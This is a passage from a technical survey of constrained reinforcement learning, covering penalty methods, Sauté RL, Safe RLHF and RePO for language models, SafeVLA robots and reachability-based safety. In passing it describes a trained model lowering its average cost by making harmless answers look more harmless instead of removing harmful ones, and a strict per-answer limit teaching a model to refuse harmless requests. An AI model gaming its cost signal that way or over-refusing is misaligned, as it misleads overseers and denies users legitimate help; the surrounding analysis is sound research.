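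With an infinite penalty, any policy that breaks the budget with positive probability has an expected reward of minus infinity. Sootla and colleagues use this to prove that an optimal policy with a finite value also solves the almost-sure problem. But the algorithm has to use a finite penalty n, which has the same weakness as any fixed penalty. Suppose a gamble adds 3 to the discounted reward but breaks the budget at once on 1 per cent of runs. At γ = 0.99, the later penalties add up to about 100n on those runs, or n averaged over all runs. Ignoring the reward lost after a breach, the robot gains by gambling whenever n is below 3. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite penalty as n grows, but concede that a large n may not give a good approximation in some settings.

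A second weakness is that every action after a breach earns −n, so the robot has no reason to avoid further harm. Moghimi and Ávila Pires avoid this by penalising the size of the excess, max(0, C − d). If the average excess were zero, almost every run would keep its budget. Their agent came close to zero on the car's goal task with a relatively small loss of reward.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, include the cost so far in the state and remove every action that could take the total over the budget, instead of using a penalty. This requires knowing which costs each action can produce. The total must stay within the budget at every moment, which matters when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because fuel from a later station does not help a car that has already run out.

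### Testing Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and ran each policy 100 times. They set γ_c = 1 for Sauté RL, so its budget applied to the undiscounted total for each episode. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC kept every test run within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions did not. Five hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent, so a test of this size cannot establish that a method stays within the budget with probability one.

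Their results on a Safety Gym task, measured on training data, show the difference between the average cost and the tail of the cost distribution. The point robot had to reach a goal beside a fixed hazard, with a cost budget of 20.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
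| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| TRPO with a CVaR limit | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian met its average budget even though at least a tenth of its episodes cost 52 or more. It had little to correct because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the unconstrained agent's average cost. The table is therefore stronger evidence against constraining the average than against the algorithms that enforce the constraint.

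Sauté TRPO was much safer, but not almost surely safe. In the same task with a car, its average cost was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was 0. At most about 1 per cent of episodes therefore had any cost, and those episodes must have averaged at least about 22, which is over the budget.

Sootla and colleagues also tested the method on a double pendulum with each of its two parts removed in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like an unconstrained one. Without z in the state, it used far less than its budget and did its task worse. Removing z mattered little on the single pendulum, because all runs began in nearly the same position and had used about the same amount of the budget at any given time.

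Because the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can serve many budgets. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than one trained only at 60. Sauté RL does not prevent breaches during training. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a follow-up method, Simmer, changes the budget on a schedule during training and explores more safely.

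### What the extra state buys, and its price

Suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of 1 and must first cross an aisle that costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a dusty job, with reward 100 and cost 1, and a clean job, with reward 0 and cost 0. A robot that does not know its cost so far must always choose the clean job, because the dusty one would break the budget on half its runs. A robot that knows its cost so far can take the dusty job whenever the aisle cost 0, and earns 50 on average. McMahan and Zhu prove that the reward lost by not knowing the cost so far can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

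Once the state includes past costs, the robot no longer needs to randomise. If every run must stay within the budget, every action the policy might pick must be acceptable, so the policy can always pick the best one. In the one-state example with a budget of 4 and γ_c = 0.9, the best stationary policy under an average limit takes the risk with probability 0.4. A robot that instead takes the risk whenever z is at least 1 has a discounted cost of exactly 4 on every run, and also earns 4.

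Elsewhere the stricter budget does reduce the reward. The dusty shortcut costs 1, so with an average budget of 0.3 the robot could take it on 30 per cent of runs. If every run must stay within 0.3, the robot can never take the shortcut, and its expected reward falls from 0.3 to 0. The best reward can also jump when the budget barely changes. Raising the per-run budget from 0.99 to 1 increases the best expected reward from 0 to 1, because the robot can then take the shortcut every time.

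Sometimes no policy can keep the budget almost surely. If the robot has to cross a hall where it can slip at any of 100 steps, and each slip has a cost of 1, some runs have 100 slips, so no undiscounted budget below 100 can hold almost surely. A chance constraint would still allow the crossing if runs that exceed the budget are rare enough. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on z as well as on the position. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), whose method learns from recorded data, makes this explicit by defining, for each remaining budget, the states from which the agent can still comply.

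The larger state also makes the problem harder to solve. If costs are undiscounted whole grams and the budget is 20 grams, z can take 21 values, so a map of 1,000 positions becomes 21,000 states. Three such budgets would give more than nine million states. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single state, because it contains the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable when costs need few digits of precision, or when the designer rounds the costs and accepts a small overrun.

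### Unspent budget grows

Requiring every run to keep the budget removes the averaging over runs but not the discounting. Dividing by γ_c at each step increases the robot's remaining budget z. With γ_c = 0.9 and d = 4, nine steps without cost raise z from 4 to 10.3. The robot can then take the risky action at every step from then on, because a cost of 1 reduces z to 9.3 and the division raises it to 10.4. So the policy that stays safe for nine steps and then always takes the risky action meets the almost-sure budget as well as the average budget of 4. Its undiscounted cost still grows without limit.

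The robot can also incur a cost of (1 − γ_c)d at every step forever, without waiting, because that cost leaves z unchanged.

Setting γ_c = 1 caps the true total, but over an endless run that cap may be too strict. A robot that stirs up a fixed amount of dust whenever it moves would eventually have to stop for good. The experiments by Sootla and colleagues avoid this because each episode ends and the next starts with a fresh budget. A warehouse could likewise reset the budget each shift, but the total over all shifts would again have no limit. For tasks with no natural end, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* limits the long-run average cost per step. This gives late harm the same weight as early harm but still lets the total grow without limit.

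## Language models and robot models trained under a cost limit

In 2023, researchers at Peking University began training language models under a cost limit. No simulator can measure whether text is harmful, so people have to supply the cost. *BeaverTails* reported a first trial with PPO-Lagrangian in July 2023, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) described the full method three months later.

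### Separate judgements of help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people ranking pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. When people give only a single ranking, they have to weigh help against harm themselves. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

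Dai and colleagues therefore asked their 70 annotators for both judgements. The annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when one ranking covered both.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C(x, y), and the safety labels fix its zero point, so that unsafe answers should have positive costs and safe answers negative ones. The cost model estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe as 1/(1 + e^(−C)). A cost of 0 means 50 per cent, a cost of 5 means 99.3 per cent, and a cost of −10 means about 0.005 per cent.

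### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)]  subject to  E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where the averages run over prompts and answers. The budget d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. PPO trains the language model, with a Lagrange multiplier that follows the rule

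ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĵ_c − d),

where Ĵ_c is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive and makes it change faster when it is already large. If α = 0.01 and the average cost is 6 above the budget, one update raises λ by about 6 per cent when λ is 1 and by about 13 per cent when λ is 2.

At each step, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The cost model scores only the finished answer, so the whole cost falls on the last token. A small penalty on every token helps keep the model close to its starting point. One could equally treat the whole answer as a single action. The objective has no discount factor, and because each answer gets one score, there are no early and late harms to weigh against each other.

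Discounting matters again if each token has its own cost. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) formulates the problem this way and limits the expected discounted sum of these costs, so harm late in a long answer counts for little.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each of three rounds, they collected and labelled answers, trained the reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model to find new prompts that drew harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, annotators marked 53.08 per cent of the answers as harmful before training and 2.45 per cent after the third round. When human judges compared the models' answers in pairs, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

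The constraint alone cannot explain the improvement, because every round also added new labels and later rounds added new attacks. Dai and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by comparing it with fixed penalties, using seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other. GPT-4 judged that even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

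All of this concerns single answers. Dai and colleagues leave conversations with several turns, where harm can build up across answers, to future work.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

When the limit applies to the average cost over prompts, safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is almost certainly harmful. If costs could not be negative, a limit of 0 would rule out every harmful answer.

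A cost of −10 means only that the cost model is very confident an answer is safe, not that the answer prevents any harm. Training can therefore lower the average cost by making harmless answers look even more harmless. A stricter budget doesn't necessarily help. If safe answers can reach −20, a budget of −3 still allows almost 85 per cent of answers to have costs slightly above zero.

Peng and colleagues replace C with max(0, C), so that safe answers count as zero cost. Their algorithm, RePO, splits each batch of answers by the sign of C. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus a cost penalty. The penalty weight never falls, and it grows, up to a cap, as long as any answer is unsafe.

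They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Unsafe, by cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
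| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Both Safe RLHF models have an average cost far below zero, yet 9 and 23 per cent of their answers have positive costs. For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO reach similar average costs, but RePO produces fewer than half as many unsafe answers, as one would expect if offsetting were the problem. The Llama result is harder to interpret because RePO also lowered the average cost much further.

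In a more direct test, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the same limit on average cost did not make it safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

The cost model that graded these answers was also used to train the models, so the grades may make both methods look safer than they are. GPT-4 rated 28 to 31 per cent of RePO's answers unsafe, though most of the answers it judged were to other prompts. Removing the offsetting therefore does not make every answer safe.

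### The case for keeping the average

An average is much easier to optimise. The average of max(0, C) can never be below zero, so no policy can meet Slater's condition for a budget of 0. Peng and colleagues accept that their penalty weight is not a true Lagrange multiplier, and that finding a model safe on every answer may be impossible. Once the weight reaches its cap, RePO trains with a fixed penalty again.

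The combined cost model of Dai and colleagues gave about 14 per cent of test answers a cost with the wrong sign. Under a limit on average cost, errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. A limit on every answer instead counts each false alarm as a violation, which could teach the language model to refuse harmless requests.

But an average depends on how large the costs are, and rankings give little information about their size. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that cost models trained on rankings tend to produce symmetric distributions, while true costs in control tasks often have a long tail because one collision leads to more. Such a model underestimates the average cost, so a policy can appear to meet its budget when it does not. Their remedy pushes the learned costs of unsafe runs further above zero. The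 argument about collisions does not necessarily apply to written answers.

The limit could also apply to the average of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) instead of the average of C. This new average estimates the share of unsafe answers. In the two-answer example it is about one half, so a limit of 5 per cent would reject that model.

Later methods change different parts of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and adds a statistical guarantee. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, while SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward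 against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. A limit on average cost is still common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the standard objective for its language-model experiment.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "fetch a cup", and outputs a robot's movements. Costs can build up over the many steps of a run. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two costs to train such a model in simulated houses. The robot cost is 1 on each step where the robot hits something that could damage it. The object cost is 1 on each step where one object unrelated to the task moves or turns by more than a threshold, and 2 if several do.

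Zhang and colleagues' stated goal is to keep the discounted sum of each cost at or below 0 on every run. Neither cost can be negative, so this is a "never" requirement whatever the discount factor. They considered that problem infeasible to solve directly with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average undiscounted total instead, using a Lagrange multiplier for each cost. They set the limit at 20 per cent of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a version of the same base model trained only to complete its tasks.

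The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for cost.

| Task | Method | Success | Robot cost per run | Object cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.0 | 0.34 |
| Find an object | FLaRe with penalty | 75.0% | 4.4 | 0.34 |
| Find an object | SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.7 | 0.16 |
| Pick it up | FLaRe | 91.2% | 5.5 | 1.55 |
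| Pick it up | FLaRe with penalty | 91.8% | 7.2 | 0.28 |
| Pick it up | SafeVLA | 92.8% | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Find and fetch it | FLaRe | 60.5% | 41.4 | 1.96 |
| Find and fetch it | FLaRe with penalty | 45.0% | 16.2 | 2.03 |
| Find and fetch it | SafeVLA | 63.7% | 7.9 | 0.15 |

Some of these figures are uncertain, since another table in the paper gives SafeVLA a robot cost of 1.0 for picking up and an object cost of 1.05 for fetching. The overall improvement is large either way, and Zhang and colleagues report it as 83.58 per cent in the NeurIPS 2025 version. Changing the budget also changes how much cost the model incurs. In the object-finding task, budgets of about 1.2, 2.5 and 6.2 led to average total costs of 1.2, 1.9 and 5.9.

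SafeVLA was still far from never causing damage. In the fetch task, it averaged about eight steps with a damaging collision per run, close to its budget of roughly 8.7, so the training more or less satisfied the average constraint. When the researchers changed the colours in the houses, the robot's cost rose to 14.5.

Zhang and colleagues also report that no SafeVLA run in their test set had a cost above 10, while FLaRe's worst run had a cost of 358. They do not say which task these figures cover. It is probably not fetching, because SafeVLA's average cost on that task was about 8, and a maximum of 10 would require nearly every run to be close to the maximum.

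In this first version of SafeVLA, the policy receives a window of recent states and actions, but each cost depends on a single step. The costs therefore cannot express a rule such as "put the knife down before approaching a person", and the experiments test no rule about order. Zhang and colleagues also note that their constraints do not depend on the instruction. They tested only in simulation, and expect real robots to need external protection such as physical barriers or filters on their actions.

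More recent robotics papers either keep the cost limit or try to replace it. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained MDP but trains inside a learned model of the world, so the robot's unsafe attempts are only simulated. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone usually makes safety a soft objective, and adds a layer that enforces constraints while the robot acts. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns which states are still safe and switches from the task to recovery near the edge of the safe region. Across five benchmarks, it reports 57 per cent less cumulative cost than SafeVLA on average and a success rate 0.13 higher, though some cost remains.

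### Agents that talk and use tools

A language model that acts as an agent also takes many steps, such as turns in a conversation or calls to a search engine. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a step is one turn of a customer-service dialogue. Each decision has a cost that represents limited resources or company policy, and a threshold limits the aggregate cost, as in an ordinary constrained MDP.

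For spending, a limit on each run is often more natural than a limit on expected cost. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) argues that expected-cost limits do not directly express whether an individual request stays within its budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives every tool call a price and every task a hard budget. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) limits the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning and gives the reward only if the whole episode stays within the limit.

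Unlike the warehouse robot, these agents need no separate counter to record what happened, because their state is usually the whole text so far, including earlier tool calls and replies. A cost function that takes the same text as input could penalize an agent for deleting a file before asking permission. However, the constraints in these four papers limit totals, and a total of prices or tokens is the same whether the agent asks before or after deleting the file.

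## Never entering a dangerous state

A single fall breaks the warehouse robot's second requirement, G ¬pit, so a total is the wrong kind of quantity for it. A designer can still try to express the requirement as a cost that is 1 on the step when the robot first enters the pit and 0 on every other step. Let T be the number of that step, with T = ∞ if the robot never falls. The discounted cost of a run is then γ_c^T, which is 0 when T is infinite. The designer cares about the failure probability, P(T < ∞), but a constrained MDP limits the average discounted cost, E[γ_c^T].

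Other ways of assigning a cost to the fall lead to the same constraint. If the robot cannot climb out and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in the pit, each run has a discounted cost of γ_c^T / (1 − γ_c). At γ_c = 0.99 this is 100 times the previous cost, so a budget 100 times as large permits the same policies.

### When the worse policy passes

Take γ_c = 0.99 and a budget of 0.1, and compare two policies. The first drives along the edge of the pit all day and falls in with probability 0.001 at each step. Its expected discounted cost is

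Σ 0.001 × (0.99 × 0.999)ᵗ = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.091,

which is within the budget. Yet its chance of surviving n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so this robot is certain to fall in eventually.

The second policy crosses a plank over the pit on its first step, with a 0.2 chance of falling, and then works in a hall with no pit. Its expected discounted cost is 0.2, so the budget excludes it, although 80 per cent of its runs never fail. At ten steps a second, the first policy is more likely than the second to have failed after about 22 seconds.

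A tighter budget only delays the fall. With d = 0.001, the constraint still allows the robot to fall in with probability 0.00001 at each step. At that rate, it lasts less than three hours on average.

### Why no budget matches a failure probability

Suppose the designer wants a failure probability of at most δ over an endless run, for some δ strictly between 0 and 1. No budget d permits exactly the policies that meet this requirement:

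- If d is positive, a robot can stay safe until a step t so late that γ_c^t ≤ d, and then drive into the pit. It keeps the budget and fails with certainty.
- If d is zero, the budget excludes every policy with any risk of a fall, including those whose risk is at most δ.

The argument holds in any warehouse where the robot can wait before falling and can also take a single small risk, so adjusting the budget d to the site does not help. It also works with a stationary policy in place of the deliberate late fall. If the risk at every step is small enough, the policy stays within any given positive budget, yet the robot is certain to fall eventually.

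This happens because distant events barely change a discounted sum. If two policies behave identically for the first t steps, their expected discounted costs differ by at most γ_c^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Their failure probabilities can still differ by as much as 1, because a failure counts the same at any step. The same mismatch matters for theorems about translating temporal properties into rewards.

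Averaging does not cause the problem here, since a failure probability is itself an average. A lack of memory does not cause it either, because the robot's position shows whether it is in the pit.

### Zero budgets, short runs and undiscounted costs

Discounted costs can express "never, almost surely" with a budget of zero. A fall at time T has discounted cost γ_c^T, which is positive whenever T is finite, so the average cost is zero only if the robot falls with probability zero. This holds for any discount factor above zero, however strongly it shrinks late harm.

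A budget of zero is hard to train under, because no policy can have a cost strictly below it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) compared methods under a cost limit of zero on 11 simulated control tasks, with an adversary disturbing the robots. To two decimal places, the average cost was above zero on all 11 tasks for PPO-Lagrangian, and on nine each for SAC-Lagrangian and the projection method PCPO. On one task, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 153. A zero budget also rules out every policy if each route past the pit carries some risk.

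Another reply is that real runs end. Over H steps, numbered 0 to H − 1, every run that fails has a discounted cost of at least γ_c^(H−1). Therefore

failure probability ≤ expected discounted cost / γ_c^(H−1).

To guarantee a failure probability of at most 10 per cent at γ_c = 0.99, the budget has to be about 0.037 for runs of 100 steps and 0.0000044 for runs of 1,000. These budgets also exclude many acceptable policies. A robot that takes a 4 per cent risk of failure on its first step and none afterwards exceeds the 100-step budget, and any first-step risk above about one in 230,000 exceeds the 1,000-step budget.

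A budget of 0.1, by contrast, permits every policy with a failure probability of at most 10 per cent, because discounting can only lower the cost of a fall, but it also permits policies that fail far more often. Raising γ_c brings the two budgets closer together but slows convergence. At γ_c = 0.999, the strict budget for 1,000 steps rises to about 0.037.

Setting γ_c = 1 solves the problem exactly. A run then costs 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it does not, so the expected cost is the failure probability. Boole's inequality is exact here because each run incurs the cost at most once. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) uses this idea for a very general class of systems, including those with continuous states. It rewrites the probability of ever reaching a given set of states as an undiscounted total cost in a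 modified process, so that the theory of total costs applies.

Without discounting, the Bellman update is no longer a contraction. Suppose the robot is parked and its only action is to wait. The Bellman equation for its failure probability is then V(s) = V(s), which every number solves. Repeated updates leave the initial guess unchanged, so a guess of 0 stays correct, while a guess of 1 stays at 1, which would mean certain failure. The values in a table can start at 0, but a neural network starts with arbitrary values, and its errors need not fade.

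If the reward keeps its discount factor, reward and harm also no longer fit into one linear program.

### A limit for each starting state

Several methods that their designers call state-wise or step-wise aim to be stricter than a budget that only has to hold on average across runs. They differ in which average they remove.

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), the algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose, removes the average over starting states. It requires

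E[ Σ (γ_c)ᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ] ≤ d

for every starting state s from which some policy can comply. The exception is necessary. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so no policy can save it if an obstacle is 30 metres away. Ma and colleagues call their requirement statewise safety, although it still limits a discounted sum and not the cost of each step.

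An ordinary Lagrangian method has one multiplier, while FAC trains a neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state. λ(s) should be zero where the robot's cost is below the limit, and should settle at a positive number where the limit restricts the robot. Where no policy can meet the limit, the cost stays above it and λ(s) keeps rising. The network can therefore identify these states, and the experiments treated any value above 2 as infinite. In one episode, moving blocks closed in on the robot and the multiplier rose above 2. The robot turned away and waited, and the multiplier fell once the blocks had moved on.

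FAC greatly reduced the number of episodes in which more than 10 per cent of actions were dangerous. In the car's goal task, 8 of its 100 test episodes exceeded this limit, compared with 47 for PPO-Lagrangian, 69 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 77 for CPO. In the point robot's button task, FAC had 3 such episodes and the others had between 52 and 73. FAC earned the lowest reward of the four methods in both tasks.

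That loss is expected, because the requirement is stricter. Ma and colleagues prove that if every starting state can meet its limit, any policy that meets all the limits also meets their average. The policies that meet all the limits are then a subset of those that meet the average, so the best of them cannot earn more reward. Yet Ma and colleagues also state a theorem, under convexity assumptions, that the best reward under their limits is at least as high as under a limit on the average, which can be true only when the two are equal.

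FAC's requirement makes no difference in the pit example if all runs begin in the same state. Gan and Mandal propose limiting future cost after every history, but even this does not exclude the robot at the edge of the pit, because as long as the robot has not fallen, its expected discounted future cost is 0.091, however long it has been driving.

### Violations counted at every step

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies undiscounted episodes of H steps. A state s is unsafe if its cost c(s) is above a threshold τ. The learner's violation at each step is max(0, c(s) − τ), so a safe step cannot make up for an unsafe one. A policy is acceptable only if it has zero probability of entering an unsafe state during the episode.

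To avoid unsafe states, the robot also has to avoid states from which it might be unable to escape them. A robot that is rolling too fast to stop is still on dry floor, but it has already lost. Xiong and colleagues find these states by working backwards from the last step. If U_h is the set of states to avoid at step h, then

U_h = U_{h+1} ∪ { s : every action in s has a possible next state in U_{h+1} },

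and U_H is the set of unsafe states itself. An action is safe if none of its possible next states is in the set for the next step.

Their algorithm, SUCBVI, has to discover these sets. It starts by assuming that no action leads to a dangerous state. It records each next state it observes, recalculates the sets before every episode, and looks for the highest reward among the actions that still appear safe. Each combination of step, state, action and next state can be new only once, so with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are at most S²AH new transitions. Each can lead to violations for the rest of its episode. For 20 states, four actions and ten steps, the bound is 16,000 new transitions and a total violation of 160,000, ignoring constants.

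The other part of the bound comes from noise in the measured costs and grows like √(Sn) over n steps. If the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, this part stops growing, and the total violation stays below a limit that does not depend on n. In general, though, the square-root growth is unavoidable. Xiong and colleagues prove that any learner that always loses less than about 4 per cent of the maximum possible reward will have violations of this order in some environment.

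Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, deal with environments that have too many states to list. Earlier algorithms for this setting needed to be told a safe action for every state, or a set of transitions known to be safe. Wei and colleagues need neither. At each step, their algorithm picks the action a that maximises

estimated future reward − Z · max(0, estimated cost of a),

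where a positive cost means a violation. Both estimates are optimistic, so the algorithm tries doubtful actions early and learns quickly which ones are bad. The penalty weight Z never falls. It rises with each violation and is also kept at or above a floor that grows with the number of episodes. The total violation over K episodes grows like √K when costs are linear in known features of the state and action.

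This formula penalises only the immediate cost of an action. This is enough because Wei and colleagues assume that every state has a safe action, even if the learner does not know which one. The speeding car violates that assumption. Xiong and colleagues assume only that some policy is safe from the starting state, so they need the backward calculation.

Neither method discounts late harm, so both would rank the two policies at the pit correctly over a long enough episode. However, both methods learn by making mistakes. Without prior knowledge, a robot cannot know that a pit is dangerous until it has been in one, and a bound that keeps the total growing slowly is little help if the first fall destroys the robot. Such bounds are more useful for training in a simulator, or for harms that the robot survives.

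The backward calculation also treats every possible outcome the same, however unlikely. An action is unsafe if it has even a one-in-a-billion chance of making the robot slip into the pit. This is what "almost surely" requires, but it has the same drawback as a zero budget.

### The worst margin along a run

A method from control theory, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, replaces the cost with a margin g(s), which is positive or zero in acceptable states and negative in failure states. For the warehouse robot, g could be the distance to the edge of the pit, with a minus sign inside it. What matters is the smallest margin during a run. If the next state s′ is determined by the present state and action, the best achievable value satisfies

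V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

The robot can stay out of the pit forever if and only if V(s) is at least 0. This condition involves no sum that must be kept finite, so nobody has to choose a budget.

This equation has the same weakness as the undiscounted cost. For a parked robot it becomes V(s) = min{g(s), V(s)}, which every number up to g(s) solves. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues restored the contraction by introducing a discount factor:

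V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

Learning methods can now use it like an ordinary Bellman equation, and as γ approaches 1, it approaches the original.

For any fixed γ below 1, however, the sign of V can be wrong. Let the margin be 1 on dry floor and −1 in the pit, and suppose the robot is on a slope that will carry it into the pit in k steps, whatever it does. Working back from the pit, where V = −1, gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ on the slope. At γ = 0.99, this is positive for every k of 69 or more. At ten steps a second, a robot that is bound to fall in about seven seconds therefore counts as safe. The opposite error does not occur in this deterministic setting, where V is never negative if the robot can stay out of the pit.

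A budget of zero on discounted first-entry cost rules out a late fall, even at the same discount factor, because costs are never negative and so nothing can offset the fall. Margins, by contrast, are positive while the robot is safe, and the term (1 − γ)g(s) lets many steps with comfortable margins outweigh a fall at the end.

In return, the margin shrinks as the robot approaches the edge, so the learner can tell how close it came to falling. It can't learn this from a cost that is 0 until the first fall. In 2022, Dongjie Yu, Haitong Ma and colleagues used the worst margin as the constraint in a method they called reachability-constrained reinforcement learning. The method resembles FAC, but replaces the discounted cost from each state with the worst margin from that state.

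When outcomes are random, the version that Rao and colleagues use brings back averaging, because it takes the mean of V over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to the pit, where V is −1, with probability 0.1, and otherwise to permanent safety with a margin of 1. The average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the discounted value of the action is about the same, so it is clearly positive even though one robot in ten falls in.

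### Capping reward with safety

Rao and colleagues combine reward and margin in a single value. Leaving out the adversary, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a) },

where Q_safe is the discounted safety value of the policy being learned. If the margin and the safety value are both large, the two minimums have no effect and the equation becomes the usual one for discounted reward. If the safety value is smaller than the future reward, it acts as a cap. More reward then brings no benefit, and the agent can improve only by becoming safer.

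Since reward and distance have different units, the size of the margin matters. Rao and colleagues multiply it by a factor K and prove that the cap does not interfere with safe policies if K is at least

(2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ_Ω),

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ_Ω is the lowest safety value that any safe policy reaches. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ_Ω = 0.1, the factor is 1,010. It grows without limit if safe policies may pass right by the edge. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that very large factors can make training unstable, so in practice they tune K by hand.

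Q and Q_safe depend on each other because Q determines the policy, the policy determines Q_safe, and Q_safe caps Q. Each equation is a contraction if the other value stays fixed, but a tiny change in Q can switch the best action and make Q_safe jump. The algorithm therefore updates Q_safe quickly and Q slowly. For finite problems, Rao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best reward a safe policy can earn if learning starts close enough to a safe solution and the factor K is large enough.

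The proof assumes that every action that might lead out of the safe region has a safety value below some fixed negative number. Stepping onto the slope 100 steps above the pit and taking the action with a 10 per cent risk both break this assumption, because their safety values are positive. The guarantee therefore does not cover slow or improbable failures, which are the cases where discounting and averaging are misleading.

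The experimental results are nonetheless good. On the 11 tasks with an adversary, the neural-network version, JointSAC, had an average cost of at most 0.03, and on seven of them the average was zero to two decimal places. Rao and colleagues ran 1,500 test episodes per task, spread over five trained agents. They also tested a safety filter, a separately learned policy that takes over when the task policy is about to leave the safe region. The filter's average cost was also zero on seven tasks but reached 0.35 on another, and JointSAC earned more reward on ten of the 11. Rao and colleagues concede that the guarantee no longer holds strictly once networks replace the tables.

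### Arriving safely instead of avoiding danger forever

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start from a small base set of states in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a drone hovering well below the ceiling. They then ask whether the system can reach this set without failing on the way. The system meets this goal at a definite step, whereas there is no step at which it has finished avoiding failure.

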